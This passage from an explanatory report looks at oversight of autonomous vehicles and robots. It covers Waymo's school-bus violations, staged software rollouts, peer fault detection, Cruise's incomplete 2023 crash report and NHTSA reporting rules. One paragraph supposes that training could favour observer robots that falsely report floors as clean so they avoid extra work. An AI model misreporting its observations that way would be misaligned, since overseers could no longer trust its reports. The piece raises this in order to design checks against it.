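Violations also continued after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

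Markey's report cites this case to question the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The doubt seems justified for this type of question. A car can reject a suggested path when its sensors detect a cyclist there. But this car sent a query about the signals because its software hadn't resolved the question, so it had little basis for overruling the answer.

In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo said the update was complete. That is a bad sign, but it doesn't prove that the update failed. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the two months when the faulty release was in general use and 21 in the year after the update, most would have come after it, even though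 the rate fell from ten a month to fewer than two.

Outsiders can't calculate the real rate because NHTSA's filing treats the total as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging for Austin, where every bus has a camera, but in a district without stop-arm cameras, a car could pass many buses without being cited.

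### Releasing an update in stages

A company can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few robots first. Suppose the cleaning company updates 50 of its 1,000 robots, and the new version raises the share of false reports from 1% to 6%. The 50 robots file 1,000 reports a day. The reviewers could check all of these and a random 1,000 from the other robots. They would expect to find about 60 false reports in the first group and 10 in the second, so the problem would be obvious on the first day. By then the update would have added about 50 false reports, compared with about 1,000 if every robot had received it.

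The comparison has to use the reviewers' findings, not the robots' own scores. The company should also choose the 50 robots at random, because a group that happened to work in the cleanest building would look better whatever software it ran.

Staging works less well for rare errors. The school-bus release took about four weeks to reach most of Waymo's fleet, and the first event that Waymo later linked to it came after that. By a rough calculation, a small trial could easily have missed the fault. Twelve citations in about eight weeks, at two million miles a week, works out to one per 1.3 million miles. If 5% of the fleet had tested the release for four weeks, it would have driven 400,000 miles, with about a one in four chance of at least one citation. A 95% chance would have required about 40 weeks. The true error rate was probably higher than the citation rate, so these figures are somewhat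 pessimistic.

A trial can get around this by seeking out the situations that matter. Test cars could drive past schools at the start and end of the day, and test robots could clean the rooms with the most stubborn stains. Waymo took a step toward this in December 2025, when it met with the Austin district to review data collection on the buses' light patterns, but the release had already reached the whole fleet.

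Companies can also return robots to service in stages. After the construction-zone errors, Waymo stopped driving on freeways in May, began updating cars on 16 June and resumed some freeway driving on 25 June. The company had lifted an earlier restriction after improving how cars responded to closures like those in Phoenix, but the Bay Area errors followed within a month. A fix for known failures may not cover other versions of the same problem.

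### Robots that check one another

Comparing robots can reveal a fault that affects only one of them. In 2018, Thorsteinn Rögnvaldsson and co-authors described a system that made this kind of comparison among 19 city buses in Sweden. Software learned how the signals from each bus usually compared with those from the rest, and flagged a bus when its signals drifted from the group's. The method needs no description of the fault in advance. For the cleaning company, it could pick out a robot whose camera gives unusually bright images or whose dust container fills more slowly than the others.

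Robots can also observe one another directly. In 2019, Danesh Tarapore, Jon Timmis and Anders Lyhne Christensen tested this with seven small physical robots. Each robot watched how its neighbours moved and learned to tell ordinary from unusual behaviour. The robots reliably detected faults in one another's sensors and motors, even when the group switched to a new task.

Both methods judge each robot against the majority, so they miss an error that every robot shares. A Waymo car that drove past a school bus in October 2025 was behaving like any other car with the same software. Engineers found that fault by comparing the rate of events over time, and the school district found it with its own cameras.

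In an office, a second robot could photograph the floor after the first one leaves. This would catch a robot that had faced the wall, but both robots would probably miss the same beige stain because they share a policy. The company would also have to make sure that reporting dirt didn't disadvantage the observer. If the observer had to clean the room itself and fell behind on its own work, training would favour observers that reported floors as clean.

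### Cruise's incomplete report

In the school-bus case, people outside the company recorded the cars' mistakes. The case of Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, shows a different weakness. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car's software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and moved the car towards the edge of the road, dragging her about 20 feet.

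The car's cameras had recorded the dragging, and Cruise employees knew about it by the next morning. But Cruise's written report to NHTSA on 3 October described the collision and left out the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had planned to rely on the full video to inform regulators. In some meetings, a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and staff didn't mention the dragging.

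California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and said it had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month. In September 2024, it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports. That November, it admitted to the US Department of Justice that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

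Regulators needed the raw video of the Cruise crash. A signed log would not have stopped Cruise from leaving part of the recording out of its report, because that did not require altering it, and the software's own summary had the type of crash wrong. Regulators could require companies to include footage from shortly before to shortly after the crash in every serious crash report. This would raise privacy questions, and someone at the agency would have to watch the footage.

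The cleaning company's customers face the same problem on a smaller scale. Even if the ten reviewers do their work well, the customers know only what the company tells them. A customer who inspects a few rooms chosen at random can check both the robots and the company.

### What companies must report, and who can check it

Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report certain crashes on public roads if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The version in force since June 2025 gives them five days to report more serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or involve a pedestrian. Companies can report many less serious crashes monthly.

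A car that drives past a school bus without hitting anyone falls outside this duty. When NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation, the form listed one incident from a media report and none from the manufacturer. Since July 2026, police officers in California have been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. These notices cover violations without a crash, but only those an officer knows about.

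Other people often have evidence about the crashes that companies do report. The police may have visited the scene, a hospital may have treated someone, or another driver may have recorded the crash. The public can also check some reports, because NHTSA publishes descriptions of the crashes. Waymo and Zoox told Markey that they don't ask NHTSA to keep these descriptions confidential, and Waymo added that some other companies do.

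The company alone holds many of the details, so investigators have to ask for them. In the school-bus investigation, NHTSA did so through *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), seven weeks after the investigation began. The agency can penalise a company for giving false answers, as it did with Cruise, but only if it finds out that they are false.

The best public account of a mistaken intervention, the one from 12 January, combines video of the car passing the bus and a record of the exchange with the agent, which showed why the car had moved. Both were needed, because the video alone would have suggested an error by the driving software, and the exchange contained only a routine question and a plausible answer.
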